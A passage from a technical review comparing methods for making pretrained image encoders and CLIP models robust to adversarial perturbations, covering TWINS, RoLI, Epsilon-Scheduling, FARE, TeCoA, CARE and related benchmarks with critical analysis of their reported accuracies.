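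TWINS instead preserves the means and standard deviations stored in the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each internal value $h$ to $(h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the current batch of images. The layer also keeps a running record of both for use after training. In a robust encoder, this record comes from attacked ImageNet images.

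1. Keep two copies of the encoder that share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers. The frozen copy rescales with the stored ImageNet statistics, and the adaptive copy uses the current batch.
2. Attack the adaptive copy to produce adversarial versions of the target images.
3. Send half of these images through each copy and compute the two losses.
4. Add the losses, with a weight on the frozen copy's share, and update the shared weights.

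Only the adaptive copy remains in use after training, so the method adds almost nothing to the cost.

The frozen copy also changes how fast the network learns. With ordinary batch normalisation, multiplying a layer's weights by ten also multiplies $h$ and $\sigma$ by ten. The output stays the same but the gradient shrinks to a tenth, so the size of each update depends on the size of the weights. Fixed statistics remove this dependence. Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients under TWINS without more relative variation, and the network moved away from its starting point faster. Robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training, but it fell less with TWINS. On CIFAR-10, it finished 0.83 points below its best value, compared with 2.43 for ordinary adversarial training.

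Across five datasets, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points. The largest robust gain was on CIFAR-100, from 23.47% to 26.73%, while robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. Preserving ImageNet statistics explains only part of the gains. When the researchers replaced the stored values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, results got worse but still beat ordinary adversarial training on some datasets. The choice of encoder mattered much more than the method, since replacing a standard encoder with a robust one had raised accuracy under PGD by 6 to 9 points. All the experiments used ResNet-50, and Liu and colleagues left vision transformers, which usually normalise differently, to future work.

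### Training the head first

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They tested six ways of fine-tuning: updating every weight, training only a linear head, and four parameter-efficient methods in between, which train a small part of the network or a few added weights. All six used adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under 10-step PGD for full fine-tuning and the linear head.

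| Encoder and weights trained | Target | Standard encoder | Robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, all | CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 50.5 | 89.3 / 51.6 |
| ViT, all | Caltech-256 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| ViT, head only | CIFAR-10 | 53.0 / 0.2 | 84.4 / 35.8 |
| ViT, head only | Caltech-256 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 79.4 / 48.2 |
| Swin, all | CIFAR-10 | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 |
| Swin, all | Caltech-256 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
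| Swin, head only | CIFAR-10 | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 |
| Swin, head only | Caltech-256 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

If a developer can train only the head, robust pretraining is necessary. An attack moves the frozen features of a standard encoder so far that adversarial training of the head can't compensate. When all the weights can change, the advantage of a robust encoder ranges from about 1 point of robust accuracy to more than 14. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, than on Caltech-256, where Hua and colleagues trained on 14,649. Plentiful target data may therefore partly replace robust pretraining, although two datasets are too few to establish this.

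More pretraining data did not substitute for robust pretraining. A standard CLIP version of ViT, fully fine-tuned on Caltech-256, reached 37.16% clean and 5.29% robust accuracy, well below the standard ImageNet version.

LoRA, one of the parameter-efficient methods, adds small trainable corrections to frozen weight matrices. With standard encoders, its accuracy on Caltech-256 was about 1% or less, even on unaltered images. These networks had not learned to recognise the objects, and the training may have gone wrong, so their failure is only weak evidence that robust features were missing.

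Hua and colleagues' method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), needs a robust encoder. It first freezes the encoder and trains a linear head on adversarially perturbed images from the new task. Adversarial fine-tuning then starts from this head instead of a random one, and can update all the weights or only a few. Training the head first reduces the damage to robust features that can occur when a random head sends meaningless corrections back into the encoder.

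With Swin and full fine-tuning, RoLI raised average clean accuracy on five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01%, and accuracy under PGD from 40.04% to 46.25%. About two-thirds of both gains come from Stanford Dogs, where clean accuracy rose from 65.85% to 91.55% and robust accuracy from 24.79% to 45.57%. Stanford Dogs comes from ImageNet, so the encoder already suited it. Training only the head adversarially gave 91.55% and 45.45%, so the second stage, full fine-tuning, added almost nothing. On the other four datasets, RoLI's average gains were 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 in robust accuracy.

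A head first trained on unaltered images gives much of the benefit of RoLI. On Caltech-256, Swin reached 77.35% clean accuracy and 49.13% robust accuracy with a random head, 83.23% and 52.85% with a head trained on unaltered images, and 83.78% and 55.42% with RoLI. Learning the task before full adversarial fine-tuning therefore seems to help even when the encoder is already robust.

### Raising the budget gradually

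Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the same ordering problem explains most of the failures with standard encoders. They fine-tuned six such encoders for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on each of five datasets with many similar classes or few images per class. The encoders were a ViT, a Swin, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), a ResNet-50 and two CLIP encoders.

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With adversarial training at a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Some networks never learned the task. Longer delays were strongly correlated with lower final accuracy (magnitude above 0.9). To test whether the delay caused the lower accuracy, the researchers changed the order of training.

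Their method, Epsilon-Scheduling, trains at a budget of $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$ in epoch $t$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget and

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With a target perturbation budget of 4/255, the network trains on unaltered images for the first 12 epochs. The budget then rises to 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and to the full 4/255 at epoch 37, where it stays. They chose these values based on one difficult case, Swin on Aircraft, and used them everywhere.

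The table shows accuracy on Aircraft, both clean and under a 10-step APGD attack at 4/255. APGD is a version of PGD from AutoAttack. The last column gives results for robust versions of four of the architectures, which the researchers fine-tuned at a fixed budget.

| Architecture | Standard, fixed budget | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 43.3 |
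| Swin | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 | 74.0 / 56.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 11.1 | 63.1 / 41.8 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 3.1 / 2.5 | 81.7 / 50.7 | not tested |

For Swin, scheduling raised clean accuracy from 7.70% to 73.80% and robust accuracy from 4.80% to 32.00%. Robust accuracy was still 31.40% under the full AutoAttack, so a weak test doesn't explain the improvement. Both runs started from the same weights, so the standard encoder could learn Aircraft under adversarial training, but not when training used the full perturbation budget from the start.

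At 4/255, scheduling raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of encoder and dataset but lowered robust accuracy in nine. For ViT on Dogs, clean accuracy rose from 56.40% to 70.69% while robust accuracy fell from 19.97% to 15.69%. For ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, robust accuracy fell from 40.02% to 34.74%. All nine cases were on Caltech-256, CUB-200 or Dogs, where a fixed budget had already produced a working classifier. Scheduling can therefore reduce robustness when fixed-budget training works reasonably well, even though it helps when that training fails. At 8/255, where fixed budgets failed more often, scheduling gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 combinations in the paper's results, although the number given in its text is 28.

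A further test with Swin on Cars at 4/255 suggests why robust accuracy can fall.

| Epochs without attacks ($T_1$) | Full budget from epoch ($T_2$) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20 | 31.90 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 | 48.60 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70 | 43.20 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.80 | 35.80 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.30 | 24.80 |

Jumping from no attack to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and the network did not recover. Among the gradual schedules, robust accuracy was higher when the network spent more epochs at the full budget. The default schedule leaves only 13 such epochs, and a faster one raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6. A developer who mainly wants robustness should therefore tune the schedule on the target task.

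The fixed-budget results also depend on tuning. On CUB-200 at 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reached 30.89% clean and 8.27% robust accuracy with a fixed budget, and 59.49% and 8.68% with the schedule. Liu and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reached 53.30% and 19.68% with a fixed budget. The two groups used different pretrained weights, optimisers and versions of PGD, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Ngnawé and colleagues limited each search for training settings to 30 minutes, and better settings might have prevented some of the failures that scheduling repaired.

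### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also proposed a measure that combines clean and robust accuracy. *Expected robustness* is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon .$$

They estimate it by attacking the network at steps of 1/255 and calculating the area under the resulting curve. By this measure, scheduling improved the standard encoders in all 30 combinations at each target budget.

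The average can rise even when accuracy under the strongest permitted attack falls. For ViT on Dogs, the average rose from 36.93% to 41.62% while accuracy at the full attack budget fell by more than 4 points.

| Network (invented) | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 45 | 50 |

Ngnawé and colleagues defend the measure as more realistic, because a deployed system receives altered and unaltered images. But an attacker who can change colour values by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255. A security team would get a better estimate if it weighted clean accuracy and accuracy at the full budget by how often it expects an attack. If one image in ten comes from an attacker, network A scores 74% and network B 54%. If nine in ten do, A scores 26% and B 46%. Ngnawé and colleagues note that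 users can change the weighting this way, but they weight all budgets equally in their reported results.

### Forty encoders compared

Both camps tested only a few architectures. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 pretrained encoders, two adversarial losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, or 1,440 training configurations. Training used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Each configuration was tested on unaltered images, common corruptions and attacks in three norms, and the main ranking combines its positions in all these tests.

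Among 80 combinations of encoder and loss, each fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs, first place went to a ConvNeXt pretrained without adversarial training on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection of labelled images than the usual ImageNet. The highest-placed robust encoder came ninth. Convolutional networks were the best choice on all six datasets. With only five epochs of fine-tuning, or with only a linear head trained, robust encoders took the first three places. The best total score after 50 epochs was 61% higher than with five epochs and 53% higher than with linear probing. Robust pretraining therefore helped most when computing time was limited, but a standard encoder gave better results with longer training.

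This ranking does not directly contradict the findings of Liu's and Hua's groups. Only five of the 40 encoders were robust, and all five were trained on the ordinary ImageNet, while the winner had the advantage of more data. The ranking also combines five kinds of test, so a robust encoder could do best under $\ell_\infty$ attack and still rank lower overall because of its results on clean or corrupted images.

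The winning configuration used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first part rewards correct answers on the unaltered image $x$, and the second penalises the network when its prediction for the attacked image $x'$ differs from its prediction for $x$. Unlike classic adversarial training, TRADES trains directly on unaltered images in every epoch. This might help a standard encoder learn the task early, much as scheduling does, though the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

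The researchers also found that robust encoders often did best when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining. However, all five encoders were pretrained with classic adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES. Because TRADES was also better overall, the result can't show that the change itself helps.

Moving from medium encoders (25–30 million weights) to large ones (80–90 million) raised the score by only 12% for robust pretraining, compared with 43% for standard supervised pretraining. The explanation given in the benchmark is that medium robust encoders already did well, which left less room for improvement. The robust averages are also uncertain because they cover only three medium and two large encoders. The largest networks had about 90 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the biggest encoder in *Robust-LLaVA*, so the result can't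 be extended to robust pretraining at that scale.

### Protection from an attacker who has only the public encoder

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, from February 2026, also adds robustness after pretraining, but aims to preserve clean accuracy and cover many tasks with one round of adversarial fine-tuning. Its defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders, each with its own classification head. The developer adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders that were pretrained with different self-supervised methods, then trains a third on unaltered local images. The system compares the branches' confidence, which is expected to be higher for the third encoder on unaltered images and for the other two on attacked ones.

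In tests with encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 by 11 methods, average clean accuracy changed from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL-10, another set of everyday objects. "Zero-sacrifice" is therefore roughly right on average, although one encoder lost 3.83 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, average accuracy rose from 66.41% to 94.59%. The locally trained encoder probably explains most of that gain, since SVHN has enough images to train a network well from random weights, as Utrera and colleagues found. The developer also used the target dataset for the adversarial fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't test whether one round of fine-tuning works for several tasks.

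The paper reports gains in robust accuracy of more than 70 points in some cases, but under a narrower threat than the white-box attacks in the other studies, because the attacker has access only to the public encoder and not to the developer's finished system. Arakelyan and colleagues' results on public encoders suggest that this threat is realistic. It is also easier to defend against, because images made to disrupt one original encoder may not disrupt two altered versions and a third encoder that the attacker has never seen.

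Robustness to these images does not show that the system would withstand an attacker who obtains or copies the finished system. The attacker could search for a change that makes the third encoder very confident in a wrong class. That encoder has had no adversarial training. If it is more confident than the other two, the system may ignore the branches meant to protect it. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attacks exploited mechanisms of this kind. A convincing test would optimise the perturbation against all three encoders and the decision rule together, so gains under the narrower threat can't show that ordinary public encoders make robust pretraining unnecessary.

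### What the two camps disagree about

The groups disagree mostly about what "indispensable" means and why standard encoders do badly. Liu's and Hua's groups look mainly at robust accuracy at the full budget and conclude that standard encoders lack robust features. Ngnawé and colleagues emphasise clean accuracy and the average over budgets, and blame the order of training. Both explanations hold on Aircraft. The same standard encoders learned the task once the budget rose gradually, so the lack of robust features had not made learning impossible. But even then, their robust accuracy was 24 to 31 points lower than that of robust encoders with the same architecture.

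For ViT, Swin and ResNet-50, the standard and robust versions had also learned from the same image collections, so more pretraining data can't explain the difference. The amount of adversarial training might explain it. If robust pretraining lasts 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the network trains on 130 million attacked images. Fifty epochs on 3,334 aircraft photographs supply about 167,000, almost 800 times fewer. Scheduling changes when the network trains on attacked images, but it can't make up for having so many fewer.

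A large standard encoder can sometimes overcome this disadvantage. On Cars at 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt with scheduling reached 90.90% clean and 74.10% robust accuracy, compared with 86.10% and 68.40% for a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned at a fixed budget. The CLIP encoder had trained on about two billion captioned images, and the robust one only on ImageNet. On Aircraft, however, the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy was 11 points higher than the CLIP encoder's. For a developer who can update every weight, the choice therefore depends on the available encoders and the target task. Judging by Hua and colleagues' results, a developer who can train only a head needs a robust encoder.

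## Can image-text and self-supervised encoders be made robust without losing their breadth?

Someone who uses CLIP for zero-shot classification supplies only the class names and relies entirely on the public encoder's features, without training even a classification head. An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 is enough to reduce a standard CLIP encoder's accuracy to about zero. Most attempts to fix this continue CLIP's training adversarially on ImageNet, which has about 1/300 as many images as CLIP's original training set of 400 million captioned images. This adds robustness but can narrow the encoder to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

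### Why breadth is easy to measure and easy to lose

CLIP does zero-shot classification by comparing an image vector with the text vectors of class names, so testing it on a new dataset takes only those names and some labelled images. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of one CLIP encoder this way on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, which cover everyday objects, car models, textures, satellite pictures and medical images. The average score across the 13 is a simple measure of breadth.

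The same design makes breadth easy to lose. If fine-tuning rotated all the image vectors by 90 degrees, a new linear probe could learn the rotated directions and lose no accuracy, but zero-shot classification would fail because the text vectors would not have moved. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore has to keep image vectors aligned with the text vectors of every class name a user might write, including thousands absent from the fine-tuning data.

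### TeCoA: training on class names

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's own way of classifying. For an image $x$ of class $y$, with $f$ the image encoder and $t(c_k)$ the text vector of class $k$, its loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\cos\big(f(x+\delta),t(c_y)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\cos\big(f(x+\delta),t(c_k)\big)} .$$

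The attacker looks for the perturbation that most weakens the match between the image and its correct class name. Training then adjusts the image encoder so that the correct name still matches best, while the text encoder stays frozen.

The TeCoA loss covers only ImageNet's class names. Suppose features have three dimensions, "car" has the text vector (1, 0, 0), "dog" has (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate distinguishes makes of car. An image vector of (0.8, 0, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with "car". If fine-tuning erases the third coordinate, the cosine rises to 1 and the loss falls, but the encoder can no longer tell the makes apart.

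### FARE: staying close to the original encoder

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{orig}}$, and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The attacker tries to move the new encoder's features as far as possible from the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Since the attacker can choose $\delta=0$, the loss also limits how far the features of clean images can drift. In the invented example, erasing the third coordinate would add 0.36 to the loss.

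A short calculation shows why this protects breadth. If the distance inside the loss is at most $\eta$ for some image, then for any text vector $t$

$$\big|\cos(f(x+\delta),t)-\cos(f_{\text{orig}}(x),t)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\eta}{\|f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2} .$$

With original features of length 10 and $\eta=0.1$, no cosine can change by more than 0.02. If the original encoder scored "tulip" 0.05 higher than "rose" for an image, the new one still scores "tulip" higher, with or without an attack, even if neither word was used in fine-tuning. But the guarantee holds only for images on which the distance is small, and training reduces that distance only on ImageNet photographs.

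### Accuracy on trained and untrained datasets

The table gives Nguyen and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP vision transformer. CARE, their own method, combines TeCoA and FARE. All fine-tuning used ImageNet. Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
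|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| CARE | 2/255 | 80.7 | 40.3 | 63.6 | 48.1 | 30.3 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 4/255 | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 34.5 |

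With a training budget of 4/255, TeCoA lowers clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 19 points and FARE lowers it by 12. Their robust accuracies at that budget differ by only half a point, which is too little to rank them because the attacks covered 1,000 images per dataset.

Accuracy on clean images falls by very different amounts across datasets. On STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, the original encoder scores 99.3%, FARE 96.0% and TeCoA 93.4%. On Stanford Cars, the original scores 77.9%, FARE 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%, as one would expect if TeCoA discards details that ImageNet's class names don't require. FARE has no advantage over TeCoA on satellite pictures, where the original scores 62.6%, TeCoA 22.5% and FARE 18.3%. FARE preserved the original features on ordinary photographs, but that seems to have helped little on satellite pictures.

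One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, also inflates the robust averages. Its task is to classify whether a tissue image shows cancer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. FARE scores 50.0% on its clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what an encoder would score if it gave the same answer every time. Without PCAM, robust accuracy at 4/255 averages 30.9% for TeCoA, 31.0% for FARE and 34.5% for CARE.

FARE is less accurate than TeCoA on the classes TeCoA trains on, especially under attack, where it trails by 11 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Even a perfect FARE encoder would reproduce the original encoder's mistakes. TeCoA can correct some of them using ImageNet's labels, and when trained at 2/255 it raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%. FARE also loses more accuracy under attacks stronger than those it trained on. For encoders trained at 2/255, doubling the attack to 4/255 lowers average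 accuracy on the 13 datasets from 43.1% to 20.5% for FARE and from 43.6% to 27.0% for TeCoA. This is probably because TeCoA trains the encoder to score the correct class well above the others, whereas FARE preserves the original encoder's margin even when it is small.

### Captions and questions about pictures

Classification tests only part of what people use CLIP for. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, passes CLIP's image features to a language model. Nguyen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with each robust version and left everything else unchanged, so the language model received features from an encoder it had not been trained with.

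On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, clean accuracy was 74.5% with the original encoder, 68.3% with FARE and 63.2% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the picture, the figures were 37.1%, 27.6% and 20.7%. FARE lost about 8% of the original accuracy on general questions and 26% on questions about text. Adversarial fine-tuning may hurt reading more because small letters depend on fine detail. Under attack at 4/255, the original encoder's accuracy fell to 0% on both sets, while FARE kept 30.5% on VQAv2 and 10.9% on TextVQA, and TeCoA kept 31.7% and 9.3%.

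FARE also beat TeCoA in captioning. On COCO, the original encoder scored 115.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, while FARE scored 102.4 and TeCoA 88.3. Under attack at 4/255, the original encoder fell to 3.1, FARE to 40.9 and TeCoA to 35.3. An encoder that stays close to the original features is the safer replacement in a system already built around them.

### Combining the two methods

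TeCoA and FARE have different weaknesses, so combining them might help. Averaging the weights of two separately trained encoders tends to work badly because the weights diverge too much during training. CARE avoids this by training both encoders at the same time.

1. Start two encoders from the same CLIP weights. One uses TeCoA's loss and the other uses FARE's.
2. For each batch of images, compute a shared starting perturbation that disturbs both encoders, then let each attack continue separately.
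3. Add a term to each loss that rewards agreement on clean images. The TeCoA-based encoder has to match the other's features, and the FARE-based encoder has to match the other's class scores.
4. After every step, move a third set of weights slightly towards the average of the two.

Only the third encoder is used after training, so the combination adds no computation at inference. Trained at 4/255, it has higher clean and robust accuracy than both methods on ImageNet and on the 13 datasets. Much of this comes from the FARE-based encoder inside CARE, which by itself reached 61.4% clean and 33.3% robust accuracy on the 13 datasets, about one point below the combined encoder on each. The TeCoA-based encoder scored 50.5% and 28.4%, lower than plain TeCoA. Training CARE also requires updating two large encoders instead of one, and the comparison doesn't test how much the single methods would gain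 from the extra computation.

The benefit is less clear with ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder. CARE was best on the 13 datasets, with 49.1% clean and 25.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 25.4%, below TeCoA's 28.6%.

CARE on ViT-L/14 has the highest average robust accuracy of the encoders that Nguyen and colleagues compared. Clean accuracy on the 13 datasets falls by about 11 points, from 73.1% to 62.2%, and two-thirds of CARE's answers there are still wrong under attack at 4/255. The comparison doesn't show that CARE is the strongest robust encoder of 2026, because on ViT-L/14 it covered only TeCoA, FARE and the original CLIP.

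### Adversarial pretraining from the start

The comparison left out encoders that had adversarial training during pretraining itself. In its simplest form, this puts the attacker inside CLIP's original loss. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $c_i$, the loss for one image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta),t(c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i+\delta),t(c_j))/\tau\big)},$$

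where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates matching from non-matching captions. The formula is almost the same as TeCoA's, but the captions of the other images in the batch take the place of the fixed list of class names. If some captions mention the make of a car, the features have to keep that information. In principle, then, adversarial pretraining removes the cause of TeCoA's narrowness.

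The obstacle is the extra computation needed to train adversarially on hundreds of millions of images. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G were pretrained this way, but there is no standard encoder of equal size and training data to compare them with, so it is still unclear how much this pretraining reduces performance on clean images. It is also unclear whether it would outperform CARE.

### Robustness borrowed from an ordinary encoder

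Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) look for a source of robustness that needs less computation in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*. Images that fool one standard CLIP encoder often fail to fool another with a different architecture. With perturbations limited to 1/255, attack images made for other CLIP encoders reduced a standard ViT-B/32's accuracy by no more than 20% on several datasets. The researchers call this *proxy robustness*, but it is weak attack transfer, and an attacker who targeted the second encoder directly would still succeed.

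A frozen standard ViT-B/16 serves as the teacher for the target encoder, a ViT-B/32. The training program perturbs images to attack the target, then trains the target to give class probabilities similar to those the teacher gives for the same perturbed images. To preserve breadth, the program starts with a slow warm-up that trains the target to match the teacher's probabilities for clean images. At the start of each later epoch, it averages the target's weights with those from the warm-up.

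Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested on that dataset and 15 others. The table gives average accuracies in percent. PMG extends TeCoA by also using the original CLIP encoder as a teacher.

| Encoder | Clean | 10-step PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| PMG | 55.18 | 29.95 | 5.58 |
| Proxy method | 57.75 | 35.16 | 11.43 |

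The proxy method lowers clean accuracy by only 2 points, but it also appears to add little robustness. The PGD attack was too weak to measure robustness, since it left even the original encoder, which has no adversarial training, with 17.38% accuracy. AutoAttack removed two-thirds of the proxy method's apparent robustness (last column), even though the version used here included only two of the four attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the same architecture fine-tuned with TeCoA on ImageNet kept 23.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, a budget four times as large, although its clean accuracy was only 40.7%. The two evaluations used different sets of datasets, but the gap suggests that the proxy method preserves breadth mainly by adding little robustness.

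Fu and colleagues also report an adaptive attack that follows the gradients of both the target and the teacher. The target kept 42.48% accuracy under this attack, more than under plain PGD. The adaptive attack is weaker because only the target is used after training, so any part of the perturbation aimed at the teacher is wasted.

### Learned prompts and new classes

A developer with a robust CLIP encoder and a few labelled images can also keep the encoder fixed and change the text prompt. *Prompt tuning* replaces the words "a photo of a" before the class name with a short series of learned vectors, which need not correspond to real words. In adversarial prompt tuning, the developer trains these vectors on attacked images. The same vectors work with any class name, so they still apply to classes outside the training data.

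Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that it applies to them badly. They split each dataset's classes into two groups, tuned the prompt on 16 images per class from one group, and tested on both. During training, the loss under attack stayed stable for the trained classes but rose for the new ones. The table shows averages over ten datasets for a TeCoA-trained ViT-L/14, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255. APT is the standard method, and ADAPT is Chen and colleagues' own.

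| Prompt | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 49.30 / 35.48 | 54.09 / 40.04 |
| APT | 75.98 / 59.94 | 44.68 / 32.47 |
| ADAPT | 76.28 / 61.22 | 50.26 / 38.01 |
| ADAPT with image prompts | 72.01 / 57.70 | 54.21 / 40.83 |

ADAPT raises robust accuracy on new classes from APT's 32.47% to 38.01%, but the hand-written prompt, which needs no training, reaches 40.04%. ADAPT therefore recovers most, but not all, of the robust accuracy that tuning loses on new classes. Its advantage is that it also adds almost 26 points of robust accuracy on the trained classes. Only the last version, which also inserts learned vectors into the image encoder, matches the hand-written prompt on new classes. The hand-written prompt, ADAPT and APT ranked in the same order on the smaller ViT-B/32 under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy on new classes of 13.18%, 12.59% and 8.56%.

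Chen and colleagues explain the gap between trained and new classes with a two-dimensional example. The first coordinate carries the real meaning, and the second is a shortcut that happens to work for the trained classes. Positive training examples lie around (1.5, 3) and negative ones around (−1.5, −3). Because the classes are further apart along the shortcut, a classifier trained to withstand attacks relies on it most, for instance with weights of (1.5, 3). The shortcut is reversed in the new classes, where a typical positive example is (1.5, −3). The classifier scores this example $1.5\times1.5-3\times3=-6.75$ and misclassifies it. Weights of (1, 0) would classify both the trained and new classes correctly.

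ADAPT tries to isolate such shortcuts in separate *decoy* prompts. The decoys are trained to classify attacked images correctly while their text vectors point away from those of the hand-written prompt. The real prompt is trained to classify the same images while its text vectors stay close to the hand-written ones and at right angles to a decoy's. On ViT-B/32, robust accuracy on new classes fell from 15.65% to 12.54% without the closeness requirement, and to 13.16% without the right-angle requirement. As with FARE, much of the breadth comes from staying near what the original model had learned.

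### Human judgements of similarity

Adversarial fine-tuning improves clean accuracy on one kind of task, judging which of two images is more like a third. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests how often an encoder's choice matches people's, where guessing would match 50% of the time. It compares images by the angle between their feature vectors, with no training on human answers.

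The reported gain of 3 to 7% is nearly right for CLIP but too high for DINO, a self-supervised encoder from Meta. In the detailed results, four CLIP encoders gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points across two datasets. DINO gained 0.7 points on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images, and 2.9 on BAPPS, a set of small distorted image patches. The standard DINO already scored 90.2% on NIGHTS, so it had less room to improve than the CLIP encoders, which started between 81.7% and 87.2%.

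The researchers suggest that adversarial training suppresses fragile patterns that people don't see. This is plausible because the features are compared directly, with no head that could learn to ignore such patterns. The advantage almost disappears after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the human answers in NIGHTS, when standard CLIP encoders scored between 94.5% and 95.4% and robust ones between 94.3% and 95.7%. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on clean images also made most of the robust encoders more robust. One FARE encoder rose from 74.3% to 85.6% under attack at 4/255, perhaps because the task is easy enough to solve with the most stable features alone.

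TeCoA usually beat FARE at judging similarity, but FARE did better on a practical task, detecting pornographic images. The detector finds the most similar image in a labelled collection and copies its label. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and could change each colour value by up to 8/255 to make the detector label unsafe images as safe.

| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, clean (%) | Unsafe images detected, attacked (%) |
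|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| DINO | 86.8 | 12.7 |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4 | 67.1 |

FARE barely reduces detection performance on clean images here, so the usual loss of breadth doesn't affect every use. An attacker who also knew the labelled collection might do better. When an attacker had full knowledge of a different detector, the one used to filter the public LAION image collection, that detector's accuracy on unsafe images fell to zero.

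### Self-supervised encoders

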